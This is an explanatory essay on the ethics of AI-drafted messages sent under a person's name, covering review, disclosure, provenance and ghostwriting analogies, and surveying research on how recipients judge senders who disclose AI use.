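# Provenance norms for AI-drafted messages sent under a human's name

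## What an AI-drafted message is, and who stands behind it

An AI-drafted message is a message, such as an email, letter or chat reply, that an AI system largely worded and that goes to particular recipients under a person's name. The named sender is the person whose name the message carries and whom the recipient takes to be speaking. People disagree about what the named sender owes the recipient, which might be a notice that AI wrote the text, a careful reading before the text goes out, or nothing beyond the ordinary duty not to mislead.

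Stanford Health Care, a Californian health system, built a tool that drafts doctors' messages explaining test results, such as those from a blood test, to patients. US law requires health systems to release results to patients as soon as they are ready, so patients may see their results before anyone has explained them. The physician orders a test, the tool turns the result into a plain-language message, and the physician reviews the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*). The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic is therefore the provider, the company that builds and supplies the AI system, and Stanford is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

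*Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of clinicians during a pilot of the tool in early 2025. Of the 244 who used the tool at least once, 93 answered, and 72% of those said that it gave patients better explanations. The median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. The written comments were less favorable. Thirteen of the 16 remarks about accuracy were negative, including one about "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed", and another clinician kept editing because the draft did "not sound like 'me'". The survey did not cover patients, but Christopher Sharp, Stanford Medicine's chief medical information officer, told Armitage that some patients have said they feel much better because he always writes a signed comment. Presumably they value the attention as well as the information.

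### Four roles

A doctor who writes such a comment unaided composes it, checks it, sends it, and answers for it if it turns out to be wrong. The patient has no reason to think of these roles as separate, since one signature covers them all. Stanford's tool takes over the composing and leaves the other three roles with the doctor, and the comment may look no different to the patient.

The other roles can move too. A colleague can do the checking. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed a school coordinator in Punjab, Pakistan, who reviewed her teachers' AI-assisted work herself. Software can do the sending. Responsibility for the words moves least. Farooq and colleagues remark that teachers who use AI remain accountable for what it produces. If a feedback comment misjudges a struggling pupil, the mistake therefore counts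 as the teacher's. An AI system has no licence to lose and no money to pay in damages, so responsibility stays with people, though the named sender, the deployer and the provider may well argue about their shares of it.

Recipients do not always assign blame the same way when software helps with a message. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) cites research in which readers still blamed writers, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes it had missed. It also cites an experiment on smart replies, the ready-made answers that an email or chat program offers. When a conversation about a task failed, participants held their partners less responsible if smart replies had been used. A person can apparently shed some responsibility by letting software supply the words, at least when the other person knows about it.

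### Five stages of AI involvement

Hancock and colleagues also give the standard definition of the wider field, AI-mediated communication. It is communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. The definition covers both a phone's auto-correct and a letter written entirely by software. It excludes conversations with an assistant such as Siri, because Siri does not communicate on anyone's behalf. AI-drafted messages are the part of this field in which the AI supplies most of the words.

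Two of the dimensions Hancock and colleagues use to classify such systems matter most here. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how much it can do without the sender's supervision. Together they suggest five stages.

| Stage | Who composes | Who checks | Who sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The sender | The sender | The sender |
| Rewriting of the sender's own text | The sender, then the AI | The sender | The sender |
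| AI draft that the sender reads and edits where needed | The AI, with the sender's changes | The sender | The sender |
| AI draft that the sender approves after a glance | The AI | Hardly anyone | The sender |
| Message that an agent sends with no approval | The AI | No one | The AI |

The table has no column for answering, because at every stage the recipient will look to the named sender.

Automatic spelling correction needs no notice, and Hancock and colleagues call it absurd to require one. Rewriting is a borderline case. A message is still the sender's own after a program smooths two sentences, but recasting a whole page may leave little of the sender except the intention, and the result is then an AI-drafted message.

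Beyond rewriting, the AI's share of the wording hardly grows, but the sender's attention shrinks. Suppose one doctor checks a draft against the laboratory values, finds it correct and changes nothing, while a colleague sees a familiar-looking paragraph and clicks "send". Their patients could receive identical texts. The first doctor has carried out a substantive review, meaning that a competent person examined the content, checked its facts, and was able and willing to change or reject it. The colleague has carried out a token review, an approval that satisfies a rule in form while the reviewer barely engages with the content. Counting edits does not distinguish the two, since a doctor can reword the greeting and still miss a wrong value.

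Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use AI to write emails. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 34% of American adults, and about half of those under 30, had ever done so as of July 2025. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) puts the share at 20% in April 2026. The lower figure is poor evidence of a decline because the surveys differed. AP-NORC used a probability-based panel, while YouGov used an opt-in panel and listed drafting and proofreading as a separate activity, which 24% said they had used AI for.

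YouGov also asked people who write with AI how they use it, and allowed several answers. Of these people, 45% used it to reword sentences and 32% to revise whole texts. Some (22%) had it write entire documents or messages, which they then edited and sent, and 14% sent such texts without editing them. About 41% of the sample used AI for writing at least rarely, so that last group is about 6% of adults. Some of them will have read every word before sending, but the survey did not measure how many.

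AI use also varies with the recipient. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) is a small interview study in which students at North American universities listed the people they had written to over six months and rated their use of AI for each group. In the six interviews analysed so far, students used AI when writing to 62 of 80 groups of teaching and administrative staff, but only 6 of 30 groups of peers. They explained that an email cannot be unsent, and that they turned to AI for high-stakes matters such as asking for an extension. Six interviews are weak evidence about students in general, but if the pattern holds, AI wording is most common in messages to people who have a decision to make about the sender.

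### A condolence note and a rent negotiation

The doctor's message is relatively easy to review because the doctor can compare its content with a laboratory report. People reviewing other messages have less to check them against.

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a short condolence note to an employee whose mother has died, finds the result kinder than anything they could have written alone, and signs it. Apart from the names, the note contains almost no facts to verify. The employee reads it as a sign that the manager stopped and thought about the loss, but even a faultless note can be sent without that thought. In experiments with invented scenarios, reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) found that people treat a message labeled as AI-written or AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character. Teachers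 seem to recognize the difference when they are the senders. Of the 13 whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed, nine accepted AI drafts or greater AI involvement for lesson plans, but eleven kept AI out of encouragement and emotional support altogether. One of the two exceptions first gave the AI the personal information to include in the message. A manager who told the chatbot what the employee's mother had meant to the team would be in a somewhat better position than one who typed "condolence note, three sentences", although both would be signing words they did not write.

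The third example involves an agent, an AI system that takes actions itself. A tenant connects one to an email account and tells it to negotiate a lower rent. The agent writes to the landlord, reads the replies, offers a longer lease in return for a reduction and accepts a figure, all from the tenant's address and under the tenant's name. The tenant may read the exchange that evening or may never read it.

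Hancock and colleagues suggest that people might not object to AI in business exchanges, where they expect others to present themselves strategically, but might find it deceptive between people who are close. By that standard, the rent agent is less troubling than the condolence note, even though it works with far more autonomy, because the landlord was not looking for warmth. The landlord does need to know whether the tenant has agreed to the offer and will stand by it.

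### Disclosure, provenance and authentication

Openness about AI-drafted messages can mean any of three things, and a sender may provide one without the others.

Disclosure is telling the recipient, in a form a person can perceive, that AI was involved in a message. A line at the foot of an email or a sentence in the text is enough. Sometimes disclosure also helps the recipient read the message correctly. Hancock and colleagues give the example of machine translation, where a notice lets the reader attribute an odd phrase to the software rather than the writer.

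Provenance is the record of what produced a text, who changed it and who approved it. A patient could learn from a full record that a model drafted the explanation at 9:02, and that the doctor corrected one value and approved the message four minutes later. Even this record would not prove that the doctor had thought about the other values.

Authentication protects the recipient against impostors by proving that a message came from the account named as its sender, but it doesn't show whether the account's owner wrote the message or even saw it.

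Authentication, disclosure and provenance are separate. When a tenant's AI agent emails a landlord from the tenant's account, the emails pass authentication, but the landlord learns nothing about the AI. A fraudster impersonating a bank could truthfully label an email "written with AI assistance". A hospital could keep a full provenance record in its own systems, logging every draft, change and approval, but show the patient only the doctor's name.

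In practice, recipients treat these questions as one. The teachers, administrators and one student in the Pakistani interviews took a disclosure of AI use as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. That is a question of provenance, and a label alone doesn't settle it. The student accepted AI wording that conveyed the teacher's own reading of an essay, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in unread. One student is weak evidence, but Farooq and colleagues sensibly suggest, based on the interviews, that a statement of what the teacher checked and changed would be more informative to the recipient than the label.

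### The Vanderbilt email

One early public dispute was over an AI-drafted message that disclosed the use of AI. On 16 February 2023, days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in Tennessee emailed its community about the shooting. Two deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, and a graduate assistant signed the email. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reproduces the small print at the bottom: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". Academics use this "personal communication" format to cite letters and conversations.

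The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, broke the story in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). Its reporters noticed that the email mentioned "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one. Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Joseph apologised the next day. Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody College, said in a statement to CBS News that the email had not gone through the college's usual "multiple layers of review" (*Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*). The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) later reported that Joseph and Mohyuddin stepped back from their posts on 18 February and returned on 11 April.

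Nobody doubted that the email came from the office, and the office had disclosed its use of AI, but the note gave little detail about the text's provenance. "Who knows precisely what was paraphrased", a student named Joseph Sexton asked The Vanderbilt Hustler, and readers could not find out from the note. Benbow's remedy, more review, would probably have caught the stray plural, but it would not by itself have met Stauffer's objection that the signers had not done the reflecting themselves. Readers learned about ChatGPT from the signers' own note, so other offices might be less willing to disclose AI use in difficult emails.

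Some lawmakers have since exempted deployers from disclosing that AI wrote a text once a human has reviewed it. This seems reasonable for the doctor who checks every value, but a colleague who only glances at the draft may claim the same exemption, and the patient cannot tell how carefully the message was reviewed. Does waiving disclosure after review reward token review? What should senders, deployers and providers attach to an AI-drafted message so that the recipient can find out who wrote it, who reviewed it and who will answer for it?

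## When sending words someone else wrote is honest

George Washington announced the surrender of the British general Cornwallis in a dispatch written by David Humphreys, one of his secretaries. Washington signed it without change, as Knapp and Hulbert recount in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (2017), and hardly anyone thinks the worse of him for it. A defender of unlabeled AI drafts can argue that a doctor or manager who signs a chatbot's text is doing the same thing, with software in place of a secretary.

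Knapp and Hulbert define ghostwriting as writing by one person for another who will get the credit, where both agree that the writer stays invisible. That covers what the writer and the client agree between themselves. Whether the arrangement is honest depends more on the audience, so the defence of AI drafting needs a premise about what the audience believes. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Signing words that someone else wrote is honest if the audience knows that people in the signer's position do so, the signer endorses the content, and the act of composing is not itself what the message conveys.
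2. AI drafting meets these conditions.
3. So the named sender owes the recipient no disclosure.

We can call the conditions in premise 1 expectation, endorsement and composition. The conclusion follows from the two premises. But if a message fails one of the conditions, a label won't necessarily fix the problem. The sender might need to read the draft properly or write the message without help.

### Animator, author and principal

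The sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles, which the EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, summarises. The animator speaks the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments they express. Usually one person fills all three roles. *Interactive Footing* (2007) gives an example in which the animator and the author are different people. Ann tells a story and repeats something that her husband, Don, said. Ann is the animator because she is speaking, but Don is the author of the repeated phrase, and she holds him accountable for it.

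Ann's listeners know they are hearing Don's words. In many of the cases Goffman (1981) discusses in *Forms of Talk*, people can also tell when a speaker borrows words. Someone tired of hearing "shut the window" repeats it in a strident pitch, or a speaker uses a proverb and briefly speaks in the voice of an anonymous authority. The recipient of a ghostwritten message gets no such cue.

With Stanford's tool for explaining test results, the AI is the author and the doctor is the animator. The doctor is also the principal if they have read the draft and agree with it. Goffman was writing about talk, and his scheme has no separate role for checking, but checking is how someone comes to stand behind a text they did not write. Checking matters more with AI than with a human ghostwriter, because a speech the speaker has never read still expresses what the speechwriter thought the speaker should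 say, while an AI-drafted message that nobody has read may have no principal.

### Speeches, form letters and signing machines

Political speeches are the easiest case for premise 1. Riley and Brown (1996), in *Crafting a public image*, surveyed university business students, and Knapp and Hulbert report that most of the students expected people in high positions to use speechwriters. On average, the students guessed that 84% of such people did. Most also held the speaker responsible for any commitments in the speech. But they were less comfortable with speakers who gave the writer no credit, and most assumed that the speaker had actively helped develop the material. A speaker who reads out a text they haven't seen before does not meet that expectation of collaboration.

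People sometimes deliver or publish ordinary ghostwriting without endorsing what it says. Warren Harding, campaigning for the US presidency in 1920, realized halfway through a speech that he disagreed with it and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said." Knapp and Hulbert also describe the head of a $50 billion company who gave a talk on ethics that she had not seen beforehand, because her speechwriter had finished it late. Nobody in the audience could tell. Newsletters that carried only the name of Ron Paul, a US congressman, contained racist passages. When reporters revived the story during his 2012 presidential campaign, his spokesman said that Paul had not written, edited or authorized the passages and took responsibility only for "not paying closer attention".

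Ernest Bormann, a critic of ghostwritten speeches, thought that even a speech the speaker endorsed could deceive. In a 1961 article that Knapp and Hulbert discuss, he argued that audiences come to know a candidate through what the candidate says, so a speech is deceitful if three collaborators supply quiet humor, urbanity and subtle intellect that the candidate lacks. Knapp and Hulbert reply in part that officials and executives often speak as agents of an institution, which limits how much of themselves they can put into their words. That reply is fair for a budget statement but weaker for a campaign speech, since voters choose a candidate partly for how the candidate thinks. Who composed the words seems to matter more, and Bormann's objection grows stronger, the more the audience is judging the person rather than the position.

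Routine letters raise fewer difficulties. A constituent who writes to a legislator about a bill usually gets a standard reply that an aide wrote. Most constituents probably guess this, and they want to know how the legislator will vote. The office's approval of the standard text covers every copy.

Signing machines, or autopens, take over even less, because they copy only a signature. Officials use them for routine mail without much complaint. But in December 2004, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld acknowledged that a machine had signed his letters to the families of soldiers killed in combat (Los Angeles Times, *White House Stands By Beleaguered Rumsfeld*). "I wrote and approved the now more than 1,000 letters", he said in a CNN-reported statement reposted by the political blog Daily Kos (2004). He promised to sign each one himself from then on. Senator Chuck Hagel, a fellow Republican,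 said that "some personal attention" was the least one could expect (Lawrence Journal-World, *Rumsfeld to sign condolence letters*).

By his own account, Rumsfeld was both the author and the principal of these letters, though he did not say whether he wrote one template or a thousand separate texts. The machine did only a small part of the animator's work, and people still objected. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow because it covers only composing. A better version would require that if the recipient takes the message to show that the sender did something, the sender did it in person. For a letter to a bereaved family, that may include signing it by hand.

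### Papers, essays and love letters

Premise 1 also has to explain why people condemn some ghostwriting. Bormann thought it inconsistent to accept ghostwritten speeches but punish students who hand in ghostwritten papers. The condition of composition resolves this, because a teacher sets an essay to find out whether the student can write it. A student who hands in a bought essay has therefore cheated, even if they agree with every word.

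Ghostwritten love letters fail for a similar reason. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian courts Roxane with words that Cyrano supplies. Christian sincerely endorses the words, but Roxane takes them as evidence of his mind. Knapp and Hulbert describe a modern version, a short relationship in which a man hired a ghostwriter for his emails to a woman he had met through online dating. When they first talked by phone, she noticed the difference and he had to admit that he hadn't written the emails himself.

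Medical papers are a less obvious case. According to *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks each author to have contributed significantly to conceiving the work or analysing its data, drafted or critically revised it, approved the final version and taken responsibility for all of it. A named author who critically revised the text therefore need not have written it. A professor who lends their name to an article by a drug company's writer breaks the rules by having done too little of the research or the revision, and readers who trust the professor's independence do not learn who shaped the argument. The rules create an expectation about what named authors have done, and hidden help violates it. The American Medical Writers Association accordingly holds that writers who contribute substantially should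 be acknowledged.

The ACM, a large society of computer scientists, permits authors to create content with AI but requires them to disclose it fully and forbids them to list the AI as an author. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) quotes this policy and reports a survey of 109 researchers, who rated how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.95. Ratings were higher for research design than for writing, and lower for every task when a human supplied most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. Researchers care more about who did the thinking and checking than about who worded a sentence, even in a field with explicit rules.

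Respondents also expected a disclosure to say that the authors take responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 actual disclosures from two conferences. Most named the tool, but 98% at one conference and 77% at the other did not say that the authors took responsibility.

### Four objections to calling AI a ghostwriter

Premise 1 sorts these cases fairly well once it covers personal acts other than composing. Premise 2 is harder to defend because it is about AI-drafted messages in general.

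One objection is that recipients do not yet expect AI drafting. Surveys show how many people already write emails with AI, but a recipient may know this and still not expect it from their own doctor or sister. If everyone conceals the practice, recipients will be slow to learn how common it is. Nor can senders settle the matter among themselves, because recipients may disagree. *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) found that 71.1% of 291 public relations practitioners supported undisclosed ghostwriting of an organisation's blog, provided that the named author supplied the ideas and approved the text. But readers of nonprofit blogs surveyed for *What Do Blog Readers Think?* tended to object.

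Senders can create the expectation openly, though. Knapp and Hulbert mention that Barack Obama's Twitter account marked the messages he wrote himself with "-bo" and attributed the rest to his staff. If a clinic told all its patients that its doctors start from AI drafts, it would meet the condition of expectation without labeling each message.

Another objection is that an AI drafts without knowledge of what the signer thinks. Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, could listen to the arguments people put to the president and hear him reach a conclusion before putting it into words. A chatbot with a one-line prompt has nothing comparable to go on. But not all human ghostwriters work as Sorensen did. Knapp and Hulbert describe one who writes dating profiles and emails without any personal contact with her clients. Michel Anteby and Nicholas Occhiuto, who interviewed more than 70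 ghostwriters, found that the writer may help to invent the client's public personality, a "crafted self" that is a third party to the relationship (Boston University, *The hidden process behind many genuine celebrities*). An AI that has the sender's notes and earlier letters may do better than a ghostwriter who has had no contact with the client.

The reply works for style and background, but it leaves out that a human ghostwriter can notice a false claim and object. Robert Oliver, who wrote speeches for South Korean officials, said he would have resigned rather than write against his basic convictions. With an AI draft, the sender may be the only person who considers whether the content is true, so meeting the condition of endorsement depends entirely on how carefully they read it.

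People also object that words that take no effort no longer show care. But a shop-bought card with a printed verse can be a kind gesture, because the recipient knows where the verse came from and looks for care elsewhere, perhaps in the handwritten line underneath. Recipients may come to read AI-drafted messages the same way. Until they do, a sender can get credit for effort they never made, and some senders refuse it. Several government-school teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed in Punjab would not let AI mark quizzes, although an answer key made the marking easy to check. They expected pupils to look for evidence of the teacher's own effort.

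The last objection is about volume. Ghostwriting has always let people say more than they could write themselves. According to Knapp and Hulbert, Abraham Lincoln gave an average of 16 speeches a year as president, Harry Truman 88 and Bill Clinton 550. On this view, AI gives everyone the kind of help that presidents already had from speechwriters.

But a human ghostwriter has time to write only so many messages, and AI removes that limit. A legislator could use it to send 5,000 constituents separate answers, each mentioning the constituent's town and particular worry. The legislator can approve a form reply once, but these are 5,000 different texts, any of which may contain a promise the legislator would not make. An aide could read a sample, and the legislator could approve the general positions in advance, but then the legislator has endorsed a policy for writing letters and not the letter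 that a given constituent receives. The individual answers also look more personal than a form letter, so constituents are more likely to believe that someone read what they wrote. Of the four objections, this one most weakens premise 2, because the number of messages can far outgrow the time anyone has to read them.

### People who need help to write

Drafting help is not suspect in itself, and some people would not write without it. Draxler and colleagues note that word suggestion began as an aid for people with motor or cognitive impairments, who could pick a whole word instead of typing it letter by letter. Language models extend the same kind of help to whole messages.

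Suppose a man who types with a single switch enters "sorry about your mum, she taught me chess", and an AI turns this into four graceful sentences. He remembered her, chose what to say and worked hard to enter it. The friend who receives the message may underestimate that effort. Or suppose a tenant who writes fluently in Portuguese but struggles in English asks an AI to put a complaint about damp into good English. The landlord can then judge the complaint instead of the grammar. In both cases the sender is clearly the principal, and the thought is theirs even if the AI supplied most of the wording.

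A duty to label all AI-drafted messages could oblige these senders to hint at a disability or a weak second language in every email, and recipients may think less of a labeled message. Exempting only those who can prove a need would be worse, because they would have to explain themselves to strangers.

The argument shows that the use of software is a poor test of what a sender owes, but it doesn't excuse a fluent, able-bodied manager who typed three words and stopped thinking. Drafting help can also make endorsement harder for the people who most need that help. The Portuguese speaker may be able to check every fact in the letter and still miss that its tone amounts to a threat of legal action. Asking the tool to translate the draft back into Portuguese would help, though the translation may also lose the tone.

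### What senders think they are doing

Senders seem unsure whether they are authors. Draxler and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Their results are dated, but later interviews found similar ambivalence. In the first experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one unaided, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI texts and used the last unchanged from the AI. They then posted the cards on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

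In a study by Draxler and colleagues, the 30 participants tended to say that the AI texts should belong to the AI, and being able to edit the draft made no significant difference. Yet for each of the three kinds of AI-written card, only six or seven participants named the AI as an author, while most simply signed. The researchers call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

Seventeen of the 30 thought that labeling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. One considered it acceptable as long as the person using the AI reviews the text before sending it, which closely matches the condition of endorsement. Another thought that "people would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write. The second answer undermines the ghostwriting argument, since a sender who hides the AI's help because the recipient would mind cannot also claim that the recipient knows and accepts the practice.

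The second experiment compared an AI with a human ghostwriter. Ninety-six people each received two postcard texts, supposedly one by an AI and one by a writer named Sasha, though GPT-3 had produced them all. This time they picked the author from a menu. Seventy-one credited the AI and 79 credited the human. Participants who would not credit the AI often called it a tool and compared it to Word or Google Docs. The comparison is inaccurate in Goffman's terms, because a word processor helps the animator, whereas a language model does the author's job of selecting the words.

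The share of participants who credited the AI rose from about a fifth in one experiment to about three-quarters in another. The experiments differed in several ways, but Draxler and colleagues point to the menu, which listed the AI as an option. If they are right, some people don't mention AI because they have no obvious place to do so, as in an ordinary email. The participants also had little at stake in either choice, since the cards went to a website rather than a friend and nobody had been to New York.

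The teachers in Punjab were talking about real pupils and parents, and their views on disclosure varied with the kind of message. One would always tell students about AI use, since they recognised AI text anyway. Another accepted disclosure for assessments but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks meant to convey care. The coordinator who reviewed her colleagues' work expected that parents who discovered a message was AI-written would conclude that the school did not care about their child. These are a few people's predictions, not measurements of how parents react. The second teacher was least willing to disclose AI use in messages that matter because a particular person took the trouble to write them, which is where the ghostwriting argument is weakest.

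### The doctor's reply and the condolence note

A patient who opens a message about a blood test mainly wants to know what the result means and whether to worry. If the doctor has checked the draft against the laboratory values and would defend every sentence, the message meets the endorsement condition. The patient relies on the doctor's personal attention to the result, and the doctor has given it, even though the tool chose the words. Expectation is the weak point, because many patients will assume that the doctor wrote the message, but a general notice from the health system can correct that. The ghostwriting argument therefore largely succeeds for routine results. It fails for a doctor who only glances at the draft before sending it, however good the text is, and it is weaker when the message gives news of cancer, because the patient may then care a great deal about who chose the words.

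The manager's condolence note can pass the test of endorsement, since the manager may read the chatbot's draft three times and sincerely agree with all of it. But it fails the condition of composition. The employee takes the note as a sign of the manager's thought, and approving someone else's sentences is a poor substitute for that thought, however many times the manager reviews them.

A label would not help much either. The employee would no longer think the manager had composed the note, but the message would still show very little. Readers of the Vanderbilt email were in roughly the same position. The manager would do better to write two plain sentences, or at least to supply the memory behind the note, as the man with the switch did.

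## How recipients react when they learn that AI wrote the message

Recipients usually think less of a sender or a message once they learn that AI was involved, an effect researchers call the disclosure penalty. The manager in the previous section would gain little by adding "written with ChatGPT" to the condolence note, and the recipient might think less of the manager or the note. In most experiments on the penalty, participants read an invented message, some learn that AI wrote it, and all rate the sender. The penalty ranges from very large to undetectable, depending on how much the AI supposedly did and what the message is for.

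### One email, four accounts of its origin

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you letter, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had drafted all four. One group read only the email. A second was told that Alex had written it "word by word", and a third that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and "didn't change or modify the AI-generated text at all". The last was told only that Alex might have done either. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

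Participants who thought a chatbot had written the email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who thought Alex had. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But the group that received no information rated Alex almost the same as the "word by word" group did, with a difference of 0.07 that could easily be chance. They seem not to have considered that AI might be involved, although 46% of the whole sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the past two weeks.

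The uncertain group makes it possible to estimate how suspicious people are once someone raises the possibility. Suppose they weigh the two explanations by how likely each one seems:

*I*<sub>U</sub> = (1 − *p*) × *I*<sub>H</sub> + *p* × *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>U</sub> is the impression under uncertainty, *I*<sub>H</sub> and *I*<sub>AI</sub> are the impressions of a known human writer and a known AI user, and *p* is the perceived probability that AI wrote the email. The average scores were 0.13, 0.39 and −0.94, so *p* is 0.26 divided by 1.33, or about 19%. Although participants knew that a chatbot might have written the email, they judged it as if it were about four times more likely to be Alex's own work than AI's. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that the formula may understate participants' doubts. Someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than a little naivety may give Alex the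 benefit of the doubt while still having doubts.

Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including an online dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the results were the same. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that frequent users of AI penalised disclosed AI messages slightly less than other people did, but were no more suspicious of messages that came without any information about how they were written.

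Zhu and Molnar also argue that people underestimate how common AI writing is. Their participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, while 46% of the sample had done so within a fortnight. The comparison is weak because people who answer online surveys for money probably use AI more than the average American. AP-NORC's later survey gave a lower figure for emails, and Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people heavily overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. So participants may have known roughly how many people use AI without applying that knowledge to Alex. They also thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues used it less than the public.

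The penalty of 1.69 is probably close to the maximum, because Alex had changed nothing and participants could reasonably suspect that Alex had barely read the email. Few people who disclose AI use would describe it so unfavorably.

### How much of the message the AI wrote

Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida showed 1,100 people emails that a manager had written with varying amounts of AI help, highlighting the passages that AI had written or edited. According to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, a little AI editing hardly lowered participants' opinion of the manager, but they judged a manager whose email was mostly AI-written to be uncaring, less competent and hard to trust. Cardon's other research suggests that employees tolerate AI in routine information and judge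 it more harshly in performance reviews and messages of sympathy.

Employees were also more lenient towards their own use of AI than towards a manager's in the same situation. Cardon thinks they assume that they read through their own emails and make sure the text sounds like them, but that a manager doesn't. This would partly explain the double standard.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins of Macquarie University ran a similar comparison with 547 participants in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026). They showed each participant a work email or a social media post in favor of remote work by someone called JT, then told them how JT had produced it. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

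| What participants learned | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT used AI to help "refine and present their thoughts" | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Authorship accounted for about 19% of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of 0.19), which is a large effect, but the effect differed by medium. AI help lowered trust in the post's author by 0.79 points but made no significant difference to trust in the email's sender. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the text in forming their own opinion. These ratings were significantly lower when AI had written the text alone, but not when it had only helped.

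The same participants thought that people should disclose AI help with writing, and rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how such a disclosure would affect their own view of a text, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 meant no change. Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people ask for openness and then punish it. The paradox is narrower than the name suggests, because the question was about AI *help*, and participants correctly predicted their reaction to the work email, at least for trust. They were wrong about the social media post. Someone who lets AI write everything would face the full penalty, but the question did not cover that case.

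### Patients and their doctors' replies

The experiment most similar to the Stanford doctor's message took place at Duke University's health system in North Carolina in late 2023. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed a volunteer panel, almost all of them current or former patients, and received 1,455 responses. Respondents read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote half of the replies. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest, which physicians checked for accuracy and changed very little.

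Each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement. The researchers assigned these statements independently of the real author, so some were false. This let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of the statement.

Patients preferred the AI's text. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 points higher for usefulness (0.22 to 0.34) and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt (0.37 to 0.50). The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain much of the preference. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when replies were attributed to AI than when they were attributed to the doctor (0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than when they had no label (0.01 to 0.17). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between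 replies attributed to the doctor and unlabeled ones, so these patients, like Alex's readers, apparently assumed a human author unless told otherwise.

The penalty was small in practical terms. Replies labeled as AI-written got favorable ratings 78% of the time, compared with 82% for those labeled as a doctor's. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the AI label lowered ratings more when AI had actually written the reply, or when the subject was a possible cancer instead of a refill. If the effects of the label and the actual author simply add up, a correctly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labeled doctor's reply.

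The patients rated an exchange that answered a medical question, while Zhu and Molnar asked what kind of person Alex was, so the results don't show that patients mind AI a tenth as much as Alex's friends do. Volunteers on a hospital's advisory panel may also be unusually well disposed towards the hospital. Still, the Duke results give a health system little reason to fear that disclosing AI use will drive its patients away.

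### Admitting it or being found out

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured trust in people who disclosed AI use across a range of jobs. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The effect persisted when participants were familiar with AI or already knew about its use, regardless of how the disclosure was worded or whether it was mandatory.

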